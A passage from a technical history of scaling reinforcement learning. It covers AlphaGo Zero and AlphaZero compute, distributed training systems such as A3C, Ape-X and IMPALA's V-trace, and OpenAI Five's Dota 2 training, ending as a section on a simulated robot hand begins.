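A rough count gives about 3,800 petaflop/s-days, which is twice the published figure but within OpenAI's margin of error. Playing 29 million games of 211 moves, with 1,600 simulations a move, takes about 10¹³ network evaluations, and each evaluation of the 40-block network takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁰ operations. The count is probably too high because the program resigned lost games early.

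By the same arithmetic, nearly all the compute went to search during self-play. The network was updated 3.1 million times on 2,048 positions each, and learning from a position takes about as much compute as three evaluations, so learning used roughly 7 petaflop/s-days, or 0.2% of the total. The original AlphaGo's value network had learned from 30 million self-play games, slightly more than AlphaGo Zero played in 40 days. Those earlier games used no search, however, and AlphaGo Zero used more than a thousand times as much compute per move.

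This kind of training is also easy to spread over many machines. Anthony and colleagues noted that the machines can search different positions without communicating, and that each result takes less than a kilobyte. OpenAI listed expert iteration among the methods that raised the limits on parallel training in 2016 and 2017.

Carey estimated that the final run would have cost $35 million at public cloud prices, but perhaps $3 million at Google's internal costs. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) identifies AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first models trained with more than 10²³ operations, over ten times as many as any model before them. Both the design and the amount of compute changed a great deal between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master, so the 1,119 Elo points between them can't be credited to either change alone.

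### AlphaZero in chess and shogi

In December 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied nearly the same algorithm to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. The new version, AlphaZero, predicted the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess games can be drawn. It no longer used the symmetry of the Go board, which AlphaGo Zero had exploited by rotating and reflecting positions. It also dropped the 55% test and always played with the latest network. The team used the same settings for all three games, except for the exploration noise, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves.

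They trained a separate network for each game, with 5,000 first-generation TPUs playing the games and 64 second-generation TPUs updating the network. Each search in training used 800 simulations. The fully trained programs then played matches of 100 games at one minute per move:

| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Wins / draws / losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 / 72 / 0 |
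| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 / 2 / 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 60 / – / 40 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. It trained on 5,000 TPUs, so those four hours equal more than two years on a single chip. In Go, it played the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, not the much stronger one trained for 40 days.

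AlphaZero clearly beat Stockfish at chess, but most of the games were draws. It scored 64 points out of 100 with no losses, counting draws as half, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo. In another 1,200 games that started from popular human openings, it won 290, drew 886 and lost 24. The matches didn't compare the programs with equal compute, since AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and Stockfish on 64 processor threads.

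AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Stockfish used alpha-beta search, which assumes best play by both sides and skips lines that can't affect the choice of move. It judged positions with a formula that experts had refined over many years. Silver and colleagues suggested why a neural network might work better with Monte Carlo tree search. A network sometimes badly misjudges a position. Alpha-beta search passes the largest errors up to the final decision, while Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions, so the errors tend to cancel. AlphaZero also gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish or Elmo did.

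AlphaZero is stronger evidence that the algorithm is general than that it scales. DeepMind had published the algorithm two months earlier, and with few changes it worked on chess and shogi, using much less training than AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run in Go. But all three games hide nothing from the players and have simple, known rules, which AlphaZero used to work out the position after each simulated move. Dota and StarCraft hide much of the map and run on far slower game engines, so an agent could not run 800 exact simulations before every decision.

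## Training agents on many machines, 2015 to 2018

An agent that can't search ahead, as in Dota or StarCraft, has to learn from an enormous amount of ordinary play. Adding machines can generate more play, but the data the agent needs depend on its current policy, which changes as it learns.

When hundreds of machines play with copies of a network that a central machine keeps updating, the copies fall behind the central policy. This gap is called policy lag. If each machine plays for ten seconds before sending in its results, and the central machine updates the network ten times a second, the central policy will be 100 updates ahead of the copy each machine started with when the results arrive. The lag tends to grow with the system because more players supply data for more updates per second. DeepMind and OpenAI published five designs between 2015 and early 2018 that dealt with this problem,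 and they differ most in what the machines send each other.

### Gradients: Gorila and A3C

DQN, DeepMind's early Atari agent, took 12 to 14 days to learn one game on one GPU. Its network estimates the return from each possible action, and the agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The network trains on random samples of past experience stored in a replay buffer.

*Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) describes Gorila, a system that ran DQN on about 130 machines. A hundred processes each played their own copy of the game, kept their own replay buffer and computed gradients from it. They sent the gradients to a parameter server, which applied them to the master copy of the network and sent back new parameters. Each gradient contained about 1.7 million numbers, one for each parameter in the network.

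Gradients quickly become outdated. Each one gives the direction that would improve the parameters it was computed from, and that direction may be wrong if 99 other machines have since changed the parameters. Gorila's server therefore discarded gradients above a certain age.

Gorila trained for about half as long as DQN and outscored it on 41 of 49 Atari games when each test began at a point taken from a human's game, and on 31 when it began near the normal start. But *Accelerated Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that the speed-up was less than proportional to the hardware, and that Gorila was less sample-efficient than single-machine DQN.

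A year later, Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, got better results from one machine with 16 processor cores and no GPU. In their best method, A3C, each core runs a thread that plays its own copy of the game for a short stretch, computes a gradient and applies it to parameters that all the threads share. The gradients stay on the machine, so there is no network delay.

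A3C also has no replay buffer. DQN needed one because successive moments of a game are so similar that learning from them in order made training unstable. A3C's sixteen threads are usually in different parts of the game, so their combined data is varied enough without a buffer. This let Mnih and colleagues use an actor-critic method, which needs fresh data.

"Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning" reported human-normalised scores, on which random play gets 0% and a human tester 100%. After four days of training, A3C averaged 497% across games, against 215% for Gorila, and its median was 117%, against 71%. A3C used 16 CPU cores and Gorila used 130 machines, so the better algorithm won with much less hardware. A3C still benefited from parallel play, reaching a given score 12.5 times faster with 16 threads than with one.

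### Scores: evolution strategies

At OpenAI, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, cut the communication to almost nothing. Each worker adds random noise to the network's parameters, plays a whole episode with the altered network and reports only the total reward. The update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\epsilon_i$$

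where n is the number of workers, F the total reward that worker i earned, ε its noise, σ the scale of the noise and α the step size. The parameters move towards the noise that earned high rewards and away from the noise that earned low ones.

The noise has as many numbers as the network has parameters, but the workers don't have to send it. They share their random seeds before training, so each one can regenerate the others' noise and needs only their scores. All the workers finish a round before any of them updates the network, so no result is out of date.

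Using evolution strategies, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in about 11 hours on one 18-core machine and in 10 minutes on 1,440 cores, which is 66 times faster with 80 times as many cores. The method needed 3 to 10 times as much data as A3C to match it on most Atari games, but each frame took about a third as much compute because the method doesn't use backpropagation or a critic. With about the same total compute as A3C, it did better on 23 games and worse on 28, and training on each game took an hour instead of a day.

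In the same paper, Salimans and colleagues wrote that for long-term strategic behaviour "RL needs hierarchy to succeed", an early statement of a belief that OpenAI gave up because of its later work on Dota. They suggested that evolution strategies needed hierarchy less. In a policy gradient method, the noise in the gradient grows with the number of actions in an episode, unless discounting or a critic reduces it. Evolution strategies perturb the parameters once per episode, so that source of noise doesn't grow with the episode's length.

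### Experience: Ape-X

In *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay*, Horgan, Quan and colleagues (2018) had their machines send experience instead of gradients. Old experience is still accurate, and the learner can use its current parameters to compute a new gradient from it. This makes delays less harmful, provided that the learning algorithm can use off-policy data. Their system, Ape-X, used an improved form of DQN, which can learn from such data.

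In Ape-X, 360 actors each played on one processor core, with different amounts of random exploration. They sent their experience to a shared replay buffer, and a single GPU trained the network on it. The GPU sampled experience more often if the network had predicted it badly. The actors computed these sampling priorities before sending the experience, and they copied the latest network parameters about every 2.8 seconds.

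Ape-X's actors generated about 12,500 steps of experience each second, and its learner processed about 9,700, so it used each step less than once on average. The replay buffer held about two million steps, which the actors together produced in less than three minutes. After five days of training, Ape-X's median human-normalized score across 57 Atari games was 434%. Rainbow, a strong agent that trained on a single GPU for ten days, scored 223%, but Ape-X used 114 times as many frames.

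In a separate experiment on six games, Horgan and colleagues raised the number of actors from 8 to 256 while keeping the number of network updates the same. Scores rose consistently, which supports the idea that the extra data helped.

### IMPALA's actors, queue and learner

*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, February 2018) also sent experience, but it used an actor-critic method, which suffers more from stale data. It was designed to train a single agent on many tasks at once, whereas A3C could take days to learn just one.

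An IMPALA actor copies the latest parameters from the learner and plays a fixed number of steps, 100 in most of the experiments. It then puts the trajectory in a queue, which contains the states, actions and rewards from each actor, and the probabilities that the actor's policy gave to the actions. The learner takes a batch of trajectories from the queue, computes a gradient on a GPU and updates the network. Actors don't wait for the learner or for each other, so a slow environment doesn't hold up every other machine as it would in a synchronous system.

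A GPU works best on large batches. With 32 trajectories of 100 steps, the learner can pass 3,200 images through the first part of the network at once, whereas an A3C thread handles a few at a time. But the learner keeps updating its policy while trajectories are waiting to be processed, so they come from an older version of the policy. IMPALA corrects for this lag with a new learning rule, V-trace.

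### The V-trace target

Call the actor's old policy μ and the learner's current policy π. If π chooses an action three times as often as μ did, the action is three times rarer in the data than it should be. The standard correction, importance sampling, gives it a weight of π/μ = 3. Over a long trajectory these weights multiply, and ten ratios of 3 already make 59,049, so a few trajectories could swamp all the others. V-trace therefore truncates the weights. For a trajectory of n steps, it trains the critic's estimate for the first state towards

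$$v_0 = V(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^{t}\,(c_0 c_1 \cdots c_{t-1})\,\rho_t\,\delta_t, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$$\rho_t = \min\!\Big(\bar\rho,\ \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}\Big), \qquad c_t = \min\!\Big(\bar c,\ \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}\Big)$$

Here δ is the critic's error at one step, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the critic's predicted value for the current state. The product of the c weights is 1 for the first step.

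Suppose that every state offers two actions. The actor's policy chose A 20% of the time and B 80%, and the learner's policy has since moved to 60% and 40%. The actor played A and then B, so the ratios are 3 and 0.5. The rewards were 0 and 1, the critic values the three states at 0.5, 1 and 1, and γ is 0.9. The errors are then 0 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and 1 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.9. With both truncation levels at 1, V-trace cuts the ratio of 3 to 1 and leaves the 0.5 alone:

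$$v_0 = 0.5 + 1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 1 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 1.305$$

Without truncation the target would be 2.915, and without any correction it would be 1.71.

The level ρ̄ controls which policy the critic learns to evaluate. With no limit, the critic evaluates the learner's policy, and with a limit near zero it evaluates the actor's. With ρ̄ at 1, the critic in the example would learn the value of a policy between the two, which chooses A 33% of the time. Espeholt and colleagues accepted this bias in exchange for less noise. The level c̄ controls how strongly errors at later steps affect the estimate for an earlier state. It changes the speed of learning, but they proved that it doesn't change the values the critic finally learns when it can store a separate value for every state.

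V-trace also multiplies the policy gradient at each step by ρ. Of the values 1, 10 and 100 for ρ̄, 1 worked best.

The team trained agents on five tasks with and without the correction. The average score was 31.3 with V-trace and 5.0 without correction on a laser-tag task, and 229 and 95 on a navigation task. The difference was small on two of the other tasks. A simpler method, which reweights each step separately, did about as well as V-trace overall. When half of each batch was older data from a replay buffer, V-trace was the best method on four of the five tasks.

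### IMPALA's speed and scores

IMPALA processed 250,000 frames a second with 500 processors and one GPU. Espeholt and colleagues describe this as over 30 times the speed of A3C on a single machine, and their measurements give 28 or 38 times, depending on the task. A3C spread over 200 processors processed about 50,000 frames a second. According to Samsami and Alimadad, one remaining weakness of IMPALA was that its actors ran the network on ordinary processors, which run networks inefficiently.

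The main test was DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in a 3D world that includes mazes, laser tag and following written instructions. One agent learned all 30 without being told which task it was playing. The score is the human-normalised average, with anything above 100% on a task counted as 100%:

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| A3C, deep network | 23.8% |
| IMPALA, shallow network | 37.1% |
| IMPALA, deep network, a separate agent for each task | 44.5% |
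| IMPALA, deep network | 46.5% |
| IMPALA, deep network, population-based training | 49.4% |

Population-based training added about 3 points to the higher score in the headline comparison of 49.4% and 23.8%. This method trains a group of agents at once, in this case 24, and periodically replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones, so settings such as the learning rate can change during training. The other scores each came from the best of 24 runs, with settings fixed throughout each run, so every headline score took far more compute than training one agent.

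IMPALA took about 10 hours to reach the level A3C reached in 7.5 days. Using eight GPUs for learning made it another seven times faster, but the final score was 49.1%, so the agent was no better.

The deep network scored 9.4 points higher than the shallow one. It had 15 convolutional layers instead of 2, but only a third more parameters (1.6 million against 1.2 million), so the gain came mostly from the network's design.

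Espeholt and colleagues emphasized positive transfer, meaning that learning one task helped with others. The joint agent that scored 49.4% beat the separate agents on 19 tasks, tied on 3 and lost on 8. On an instruction-following task, the separate agent did worse than random play, while the joint agent got about a quarter of the way from random to human performance. On a large outdoor map that never changed, the separate agent was nearly at human level and the joint agent was far below it. But the separate agents didn't use population-based training, and when the joint agent didn't either, its lead was only 2 points.

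Training a single agent on all 57 Atari games brought no overall benefit. The agent reached a median score of 59.7%, which Espeholt and colleagues considered competitive with shallow-network A3C agents trained separately on each game. But its mean score was 177%, against 958% for deep IMPALA agents trained separately on the same number of frames per game.

### A new algorithm for using more compute

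IMPALA didn't just scale up a standard algorithm, because V-trace was new. V-trace was designed to let an actor-critic method use hundreds of machines. When the data come from the current policy and the truncation levels are at least 1, every importance weight equals 1 and the V-trace target is the same as the ordinary actor-critic target. V-trace removed an obstacle to scale, while AlphaGo Zero's training on search results changed what the agent could learn from each game.

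On some tasks, IMPALA lost most of its score without the V-trace correction for policy lag, so adding machines alone would not have been enough. IMPALA was faster than A3C and also learned more from the same amount of data. DeepMind later used V-trace in AlphaStar, while OpenAI's Rapid system for Dota relied on keeping the data fresh enough for PPO. Policy lag became a problem again when labs began training language models with asynchronous RL.

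## OpenAI's Dota 2 agents, 2017 to 2019

OpenAI kept PPO as the training algorithm for its Dota 2 agents. Between its first bot in 2017 and its win over the world champions in 2019, OpenAI greatly increased the compute, but it also changed the network, the inputs and the training settings.

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Heroes gain gold and experience by killing enemy heroes and creeps, the weak computer-controlled soldiers that march along the map's three lanes. Players spend gold on items that make their heroes stronger. Each team sees only the area around its own units and buildings.

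### The one-on-one bot

OpenAI picked Dota by going down a list of the most popular games on Twitch, a streaming site, until it found one that ran on Linux and had a usable programming interface. In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), Szymon Sidor, a researcher on the project, recalled that a colleague spent about three months hand-coding a rule-based bot, which an RL bot then beat after a week or two of engineering. Sidor said that the fastest way to improve was usually to scale up algorithms the team had already implemented. Machine-learning research had taken perhaps a few person-weeks.

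More compute didn't fix all of the bot's weaknesses. According to OpenAI, in March 2017 its learning bot could beat scripted bots but got confused against humans. The team started to randomize the units' health, speed and starting level during training so that the bot faced more varied situations, and it began beating people. When one tester later started beating it consistently, the team increased the randomization and the tester began to lose.

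OpenAI announced in *Dota 2* (11 August 2017) that its bot had beaten the well-known professional Dendi on stage at The International, Dota's biggest annual tournament. The matches were one-on-one, and a player won by killing the opponent twice or destroying a tower. The bot used neither imitation learning nor tree search. In *More on Dota 2* (2017), OpenAI added that the bot had gone in a month from barely matching a high-ranked player to beating top professionals. OpenAI later estimated the bot's training compute at 8 petaflop/s-days, or about 7 × 10²⁰ operations.

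Jonathan Raiman, another member of the team, told Synced (2018) that people started saying after this success that the same algorithm might play the full game if they could put enough computers together. OpenAI has also said that it expected to need new algorithms when it started the project. Both accounts can be true if the one-on-one bot led the team to change its mind. That change would have come almost a year before OpenAI published its claim about existing algorithms.

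### From amateur teams to the world champions

In June 2018, OpenAI was training its five-player team, OpenAI Five, on 256 GPUs as well as the 128,000 processor cores. The table shows how the main public results relate to training compute:

| Date | Opponent | Result | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August 2017 | Dendi, one on one | Won | 8 |
| 6 June 2018 | OpenAI staff and audience teams | Won 4–0 | 11 |
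| 5 August 2018 | Five top players, four with professional experience | Won 2–1 | 35 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars | Lost both games | About 100 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | Won 2–0 | 770 ± 50 |

OpenAI (2018) first estimated that training the June and early August models took 40 and 190 petaflop/s-days, figures that gwern copied at the time in *OpenAI Five Benchmark*. In April 2019, OpenAI lowered the estimates to 11 and 35 after a more rigorous analysis. By the corrected figures, the June model, which could beat strong amateur teams at the full game, used only 1.4 times as much compute as the one-on-one bot, listed at 8 petaflop/s-days. But OpenAI marked only the June and August figures as revised, so the one-on-one bot's figure may come from the older method.

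For the match on 5 August, the program also chose its own heroes, the only task for which the system used search. An extra output of the network predicted which team would win. At the start of a game the teams differ mainly in their heroes, so the prediction for the first frame rates the line-up. OpenAI computed this for all 11 million possible line-ups and searched for the best pick at each turn. In the third game the audience chose the program's heroes instead. Before play began, the network predicted a 2.9% chance of winning for the program's team, which lost.

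At The International later that month, OpenAI Five lost to paiN Gaming after about 51 minutes and to the Chinese team after 45. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that the program had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. Six days earlier, OpenAI had removed a helpful rule that gave every hero its own invulnerable courier to deliver items. OpenAI didn't blame the losses on this change, and thought the program needed more training and bug fixes.

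OpenAI Five then won all twelve of the later games against high-profile teams that Berner and colleagues list: three against Team Lithium in October, four against SG Esports in January, three against Alliance in February and the two against OG. By the OG match, it had used about 6.7 × 10²² operations of compute.

OpenAI (2019) attributed the difference between the losses in August and the wins in April to eight times more training compute. The table's figure of about 100 for August is 800 divided by eight. OpenAI wrote that it could add compute only by training for longer, but the program's experience grew only 4.5 times, from about 10,000 years of play to 45,000. On average, each year of play after August used about twice as much compute as before, probably because OpenAI enlarged the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters on 26 August, three days after the second loss.

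The April version won 99.9% of its games against the August version. OpenAI ran these games on the latest release of Dota, which only the April version had trained on, so the win rate overstates the improvement by an unknown amount.

### How Rapid kept the data fresh

Rapid, OpenAI's training system, divided the work among several kinds of machine. Rollout workers ran the games on CPUs but, unlike IMPALA's actors, did not run the policy network. Every fourth frame, a worker sent a description of what the team could see to a forward-pass GPU, which ran the network on batches of about 60 requests and sent back actions.

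Every 256 steps, a worker sent its latest record of play to an optimizer GPU, which stored it in a buffer. Each optimizer drew 120 random samples from its buffer, each 16 steps long, and computed a gradient from them. The optimizers averaged their gradients and all applied the same update. Every 32 updates, or about once a minute, they published a new version of the network for the forward-pass GPUs to fetch.

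At the peak, 1,536 optimizers worked at once, so each update averaged over 1,536 × 120 × 16, or about 2.9 million, time steps. The number of rollout processors varied between 80,000 and 172,800 during the run. The workers ran games at half speed because each machine could then run slightly more than twice as many games at once, producing more data overall.

The network received about 16,000 numbers per step, such as the positions and health of units, instead of the picture on the screen. Rendering the picture for every training game would have taken many times more compute. An LSTM, a type of network that carries a memory from one step to the next, held 84% of the 159 million parameters. Five copies of the network with the same parameters controlled the five heroes, and an extra input told each copy which hero was its own. The copies had no separate channel for sending each other messages.

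At each step, a hero had between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero, compared with about 250 legal moves in Go. The network first picked a basic action, such as moving or attacking, and then, if needed, a target from up to 189 units or a point on a 9 × 9 grid.

The estimate of 770 petaflop/s-days covers only the optimizers, which accounted for about 30% of the cost. The forward-pass GPUs and the rollout processors also accounted for about 30% each, and overhead made up the rest. The estimate also excludes failed attempts and small experiments.

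Berner and colleagues also considered Q-learning, evolution strategies and other policy gradient methods early in the project. They used PPO because it was the first to show any learning, so the result isn't evidence that PPO scales better than the others.

### Rewards, team spirit and scripted decisions

A program that plays randomly can almost never connect a good move to a win half an hour later. OpenAI therefore rewarded things that players generally consider useful. A hero gained 0.006 points for each unit of gold and lost 1 for dying. Every hero on the team gained 6 when the team destroyed an enemy barracks and 5 when it won the game.

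Destroying a barracks had a nominal reward of 6, more than the reward for winning the game, but every reward except the one for winning was multiplied by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After 30 minutes, a barracks was worth 6 × 0.6³ = 1.3. Heroes become much more powerful as the game goes on and collect rewards faster, so without this adjustment training would have concentrated on the end of the game. The program also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's, so that the two teams couldn't both gain by cooperating.

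Rewards for individual heroes can encourage selfish play. OpenAI controlled this with a setting called team spirit, τ, which mixes a hero's own reward ρ with the team's average:

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho$$

Suppose one hero earns a reward of 1 and its four teammates earn nothing, so the average is 0.2. With τ = 0.3, that hero receives 0.7 + 0.06 = 0.76 and each teammate receives 0.06. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.2. A high τ, or team spirit, matches the aim of the game, since only the team can win, but it makes each hero's reward depend on four other heroes' actions. In short training runs, τ = 0 worked best at first, and τ = 0.5 worked best by the time the agent reached the middle ratings. In the main run, OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1.

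Hand-written scripts made some of the decisions. They bought items, chose which to keep ready for use, set the order in which heroes improved their abilities, and controlled the courier. In training, the program randomly varied the shopping lists, drawing on what humans usually buy for each hero. This was its only use of data from human games. Berner and colleagues think learned decisions would eventually have been better than the scripts, but the program reached superhuman play before they had replaced every script.

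Assigning heroes to random parts of the map during training mattered less. OpenAI introduced the assignments because the agents tended to bunch together in one lane, which gave good short-term rewards but wasted the gold elsewhere. In a later test, training without the assignments went almost as well. That removes one reason to think that OpenAI Five depended on hand-coded substitutes for hierarchy, although the shaped rewards are still a reason to think so.

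### Surgery

OpenAI wanted to change the network and add game features without restarting training. Dota also changed, and OpenAI switched to a new version eight days before the match against OG. The team therefore developed tools, which it called surgery, for moving a trained policy into a new network or a new version of the game. It used them more than twenty times over ten months.

The basic trick for making a layer larger is to give each new unit random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. If W₁ holds the weights into the layer, W₂ the weights out of it and R random numbers, the new matrices are

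$$\hat W_1 = \begin{bmatrix} W_1 \\ R \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \hat W_2 = \begin{bmatrix} W_2 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Suppose an old unit outputs 2 and the next layer multiplies it by 3, giving 6. A new unit outputs 5, but the next layer multiplies it by 0, so the total is still 6 and the program plays exactly as before. Training then moves the zero weights away from zero if the new unit is useful. The same method lets the network take in new observations, such as the time until certain creatures appear.

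It doesn't work for enlarging the LSTM, because the units there feed back into one another. Random weights would disturb the old units, and zero weights would keep the new units identical to one another throughout training. When OpenAI doubled the LSTM from 2,048 to 4,096 units, it gave the new weights small random values, choosing the largest scale that didn't noticeably reduce the agent's TrueSkill rating.

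OpenAI introduced new actions gradually. When it let the network decide when to use buyback, which revives a dead hero at once for gold, the network was initially worse at this than the old script. Both allies and enemies misused buyback, so the agent adapted its whole strategy to badly played games. OpenAI solved this by allowing the new action in a few games at first and slowly raising the share to 100%, going more slowly if the rating fell.

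Surgery also left unneeded parts in the agent, because the tools could rarely remove anything. In one case, 128 parameters remained from an abandoned experiment with team spirit. A team member found by accident that setting them to zero made the agent win about 55% of its games against the unaltered version. Months of training hadn't produced this improvement. Berner and colleagues think this was because the change barely affected the shaped reward, even though it helped the agent win more games.

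### Batch size and data quality

A full training run took too much compute to repeat for every question, so Berner and colleagues ran shorter experiments of about a week each, with an eighth of the batch size they later used for Rerun, a second full-scale run. They measured how many updates an agent needed to reach a given TrueSkill rating. Four runs with identical settings differed by about 2 points, so small differences between experiments are weak evidence that one setting is better than another.

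With 983,000 time steps per update instead of 123,000, an agent reached a rating of 175 about 2.5 times sooner. Since each update used eight times as much data, reaching that rating took about 3.2 times as much compute (8 ÷ 2.5). But Berner and colleagues estimate that with the smaller batch, Rerun would have taken at least five months instead of two.

The rate might improve later in training. The benefit from larger batches was greater at a rating of 175 than at 100, and the agent that played the world champions was rated 254. Harder problems tend to have noisier gradients, so averaging over more data may help more with them. OpenAI researchers later formalized this idea as the gradient noise scale. The team also didn't adjust the learning rate for each batch size, which could have made the large batches look worse than they were.

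Old data was a bigger problem than the team expected. In the earliest design, workers sent in a game only when it was over. By then, some of the data was hours old and the network had been updated thousands of times, so the gradients were often useless or harmful. Sending data every 256 steps mostly fixed this. To measure the effect of old data, the team had workers hold their data in a queue before sending it. A delay of about eight versions of the network, only a few minutes, slowed learning considerably. Rapid aimed for a delay of no more than one version.

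Removing the delay altogether would also have slowed training. In a test where the machines waited for one another so that all the data came from the current policy, the agent reached a rating of 150 in about the same number of updates but took nearly three times as long, because machines sat idle.

To test how often PPO could reuse data, the team kept the optimizers the same and cut the number of rollout workers. With half as many workers, the optimizers used each sample about twice on average, which could halve the speed of learning. With an eighth as many, they used each sample about six times, and the agent's score apparently levelled off below 75, compared with about 105 for a simple scripted bot. Doubling the number of workers helped slightly, even though the optimizers then left much of the data unused. Fewer workers also produce fewer different games, so some of the damage may come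 from less variety instead of reuse.

Berner and colleagues concluded that data quality mattered even more than the amount of compute. Their experiments cover only early training, but the main run also depended on balancing the two, since more optimizers would have helped little without enough rollout workers to supply them with new games. The results also suggest that corrections such as V-trace might help, and the team thought methods more tolerant of old data were worth trying.

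### Planning horizon and win-or-lose rewards

OpenAI Five's five-minute half-life for future rewards follows from the discount factor of 0.9997 that OpenAI reported in June 2018. If a reward loses half its weight after n steps, then

$$0.9997^n = 0.5, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.9997} \approx 2{,}310$$

At 0.133 seconds a step, this is 308 seconds.

Rewards that far away could reach the policy only through the critic. OpenAI estimated advantages with a standard method called generalized advantage estimation:

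$$A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

As in V-trace, δ is the critic's error at one step. OpenAI set λ to 0.95, so the weight of later errors halves about every 13 or 14 steps, or 1.8 seconds. If a tower falls five minutes after a good decision, the reward for the tower has almost no direct effect on the advantage of that decision. But the critic learns that positions just before the fall are valuable, then that positions leading to those are too, and so on. A good decision then gets credit as soon as it leads to a position to which the critic assigns a higher value.

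Berner and colleagues tested whether PPO could learn from rewards far in the future. They took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with different horizons. Win rates against the original agent rose with the horizon, up to the longest they tried (between 6 and 12 minutes), although the gains became smaller. This is direct evidence that PPO could use rewards several minutes away. It doesn't show that an untrained agent would benefit from a longer horizon, because every version started from an agent that already played well.

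The agent's success could still have depended largely on the shaped rewards, which gave it feedback long before the game ended. OpenAI tested this on the one-on-one game by rewarding only wins and losses. Training was about ten times slower, and the agent reached a TrueSkill of 70, roughly the level of semi-professionals, while the best one-on-one bot reached 90. The test used 4,500 processor cores and 16 GPUs.

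A similar small test on the five-player game used a horizon of one hour, so that the result still influenced what the agent learned about early play. The agent reached a rating of 155, well above the scripted bot, though it needed far more experience than an agent with shaped rewards. It seemed weak in the opening but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end of the game, when the reward was closer. PPO could learn Dota to some extent from the result alone. Nobody tried this at full scale, so it is unclear whether an agent trained this way could have reached professional level.

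### Rerun and the value of know-how

After beating OG, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final versions of the game, observations, network and training code. Training took about two months, from May to July 2019, and used 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days (1.3 × 10²² operations), about a fifth of the compute used for OpenAI Five. Rerun was winning over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and still improving when the team stopped training.

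Rerun also used PPO, so its advantage came from other parts of the training setup. It had the large network from the start, while OpenAI Five spent its first two months with a network about a quarter of the size. It never had to adapt to a new release of the game. Its schedule changed only four settings (the learning rate, the horizon, team spirit and a bonus for random exploration), and it dropped many of the changes OpenAI had tried in the first run.

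In the days before The International in 2018, OpenAI's team repeatedly changed the learning rate, hoping for a late improvement. The team later decided that human intuition was a poor way to choose it. They also had ordinary bugs to fix, including one in the version that beat amateurs in June 2018, which gave heroes a large penalty for reaching level 25.

Rerun weakens OpenAI's explanation that eight times more compute turned the August losses into the April wins. The version that lost had used about 100 petaflop/s-days. With the final setup, 150 was enough to produce Rerun, which won 98% of its games against the version that beat OG. So by April 2019, anyone who already knew how to set up the run didn't need most of the eightfold increase. However, Rerun's results are against OpenAI Five, not professional teams, and it may not be that much stronger against humans.

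The saving was also possible only in hindsight. OpenAI learned which observations, network and settings to use partly by training OpenAI Five for ten months, and partly from many smaller experiments that neither total includes. OpenAI Five's 770 petaflop/s-days therefore include some of the compute used to make these choices, while Rerun's 150 cover only training after they were settled. Berner and colleagues, who published their full account in December 2019, concluded that surgery was worthwhile while the game and code kept changing, because restarting after each of twenty major changes could have taken 40 months at Rerun's pace. But they also concluded that a team with a finished environment should train from scratch, because OpenAI Five had levelled off below the skill that Rerun reached.

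Even with the finished setup, the order in which the agents learned things could matter. While reproducing the result, the team found that an item called Divine Rapier could make the agents get worse. A hero that dies drops the Rapier, and an enemy can pick it up, which may have made rewards too erratic for the critic to predict. OpenAI Five had encountered the item only after its team spirit had reached 1. When the team repeated the experiment without Rapiers, the agents kept improving.

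## A robot hand trained in simulation, 2018 to 2019

OpenAI Five trained in the same game it later played against people. A robot can't do this, because learning on real hardware would take far too long and a simulator only approximates the real robot. OpenAI still used PPO to train a robot hand entirely in simulation, first to turn a block and then to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Berner and colleagues limited their conclusions from the Dota result to two-team games, and the robot hand projects tested whether the same approach worked outside them.

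### Why policies fail on real robots

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 24 degrees of freedom. It had been on sale since 2005, but few people used it because it was hard to control. The hand had to turn a block on its palm to within 0.4 radians (23 degrees) of a target orientation, then do the same for a new target, and so on until it dropped the block. The policy adjusted the joint angles about 12 times a second.

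The simulator applied forces directly to the joints, while the real hand's joints are moved by tendons, and it treated soft contacts as rigid. A policy can come to depend on such errors. For example, if the simulated fingers have too much friction, the policy might learn a grip that slips in reality.

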